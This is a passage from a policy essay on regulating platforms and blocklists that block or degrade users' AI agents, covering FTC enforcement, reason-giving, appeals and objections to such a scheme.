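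A regulator would still have to deal with dominant gatekeepers. In the United States, Pattison and colleagues think the FTC could already act against some secret blocking. A platform that sells a subscription while quietly degrading its customers' agents may be deceiving those customers. The practice may also be unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. A site that gave a paying customer's agent false prices would make a good test case. The FTC couldn't create a general right of access this way, and Pattison and colleagues accept that genuine security and fraud concerns would defeat an unfairness claim.

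Broader duties would need legislation with penalties large enough to deter violations. Van Loo blames persistent errors in credit files partly on the small sums that a merely negligent bureau has to pay. He also recommends letting an agency adjust the rules, and his later essay adds that it should drop those that prove cumbersome or outdated. This would be particularly useful for AI agents, because a procedure designed around today's signatures and request limits may not suit future software.

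### Objections to the scheme

**Giving reasons can help abusers.** Citron and Pasquale doubt that this is a serious danger with credit scores, but accept that it is online, where someone can build a network of links to manipulate a search engine. Bot detection is more like the search engine, so an operator should learn what its agent did, such as sending 400 requests a minute, but not how the detector identified it. If the detector picked up only an odd typing rhythm, the honest reason to give is "looks automated, no misconduct recorded".

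A neutral reviewer should see whatever is withheld, in confidence, because companies also use secrecy to avoid scrutiny. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how teachers in Houston could not at first examine a model that rated them because it was proprietary. An attacker may still learn something from a carefully worded reason, and gatekeepers will sometimes have to accept that risk.

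Agents could also flood the appeals system. Landau and colleagues see a similar danger in bots flooding government agencies with comments, and call for more research on it. If 10,000 users' agents each appealed against the removal of the same service, reviewing the appeals at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. Since all of these appeals concern one decision, the operator should file a single appeal for everybody. For unrelated appeals, Van Loo suggests that an outside body could hear a random selection and have its rulings applied to similar cases. Operators whose appeals aren't selected would get less than the scheme's deadlines guarantee, so the gatekeeper's own human review should come first and outside review last.

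Sites may choose their visitors, and the scheme leaves them free to refuse every agent if they say so. A site need only be truthful about its reason, while companies whose decisions affect many sites must do more. A site's freedom to choose is a much stronger objection to the right of access that Pattison and colleagues propose. They compare an agent to a browser and argue that it gains nothing for itself from the pages it reads, but its operator may gain a great deal in fees or data. They also suggest that protecting advertising income may not justify a block, since users may lawfully run ad blockers. A large platform could absorb the lost income, but a small publisher might have to close, leaving nothing for its readers or their agents to access.

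American list-makers could also claim that their lists are protected speech. Citron and Pasquale think courts might well strike down limits on sharing scores. They think a duty to notify people of their scores is much safer legally, because it adds speech without censoring any. Notice rules should therefore cause legislators less trouble than any attempt to stop a company from publishing its opinion of an agent.

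**Compliance favours large firms.** A volunteer who maintains a blocklist can't afford a review team like Cloudflare's. Van Loo would exempt smaller platforms so that the rules don't drive them out of business before they are established. For blocklists, the exemption threshold should depend on how many sites rely on the decision, because even a tiny publisher can list millions of addresses, as UCEPROTECT did.

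Large operators have advantages in appeals as well. According to Van Loo, American credit bureaus have given special treatment to complaints from judges, politicians and celebrities. Cloudflare gave Google, Apple and Microsoft a shared model, while startups filled in a form. Startups should get the same deadlines and quality of reviewer as large operators, and shouldn't need a lawyer. List-makers that can't afford many reviewers can let minor entries expire quickly and remove them from the blocklist on request.
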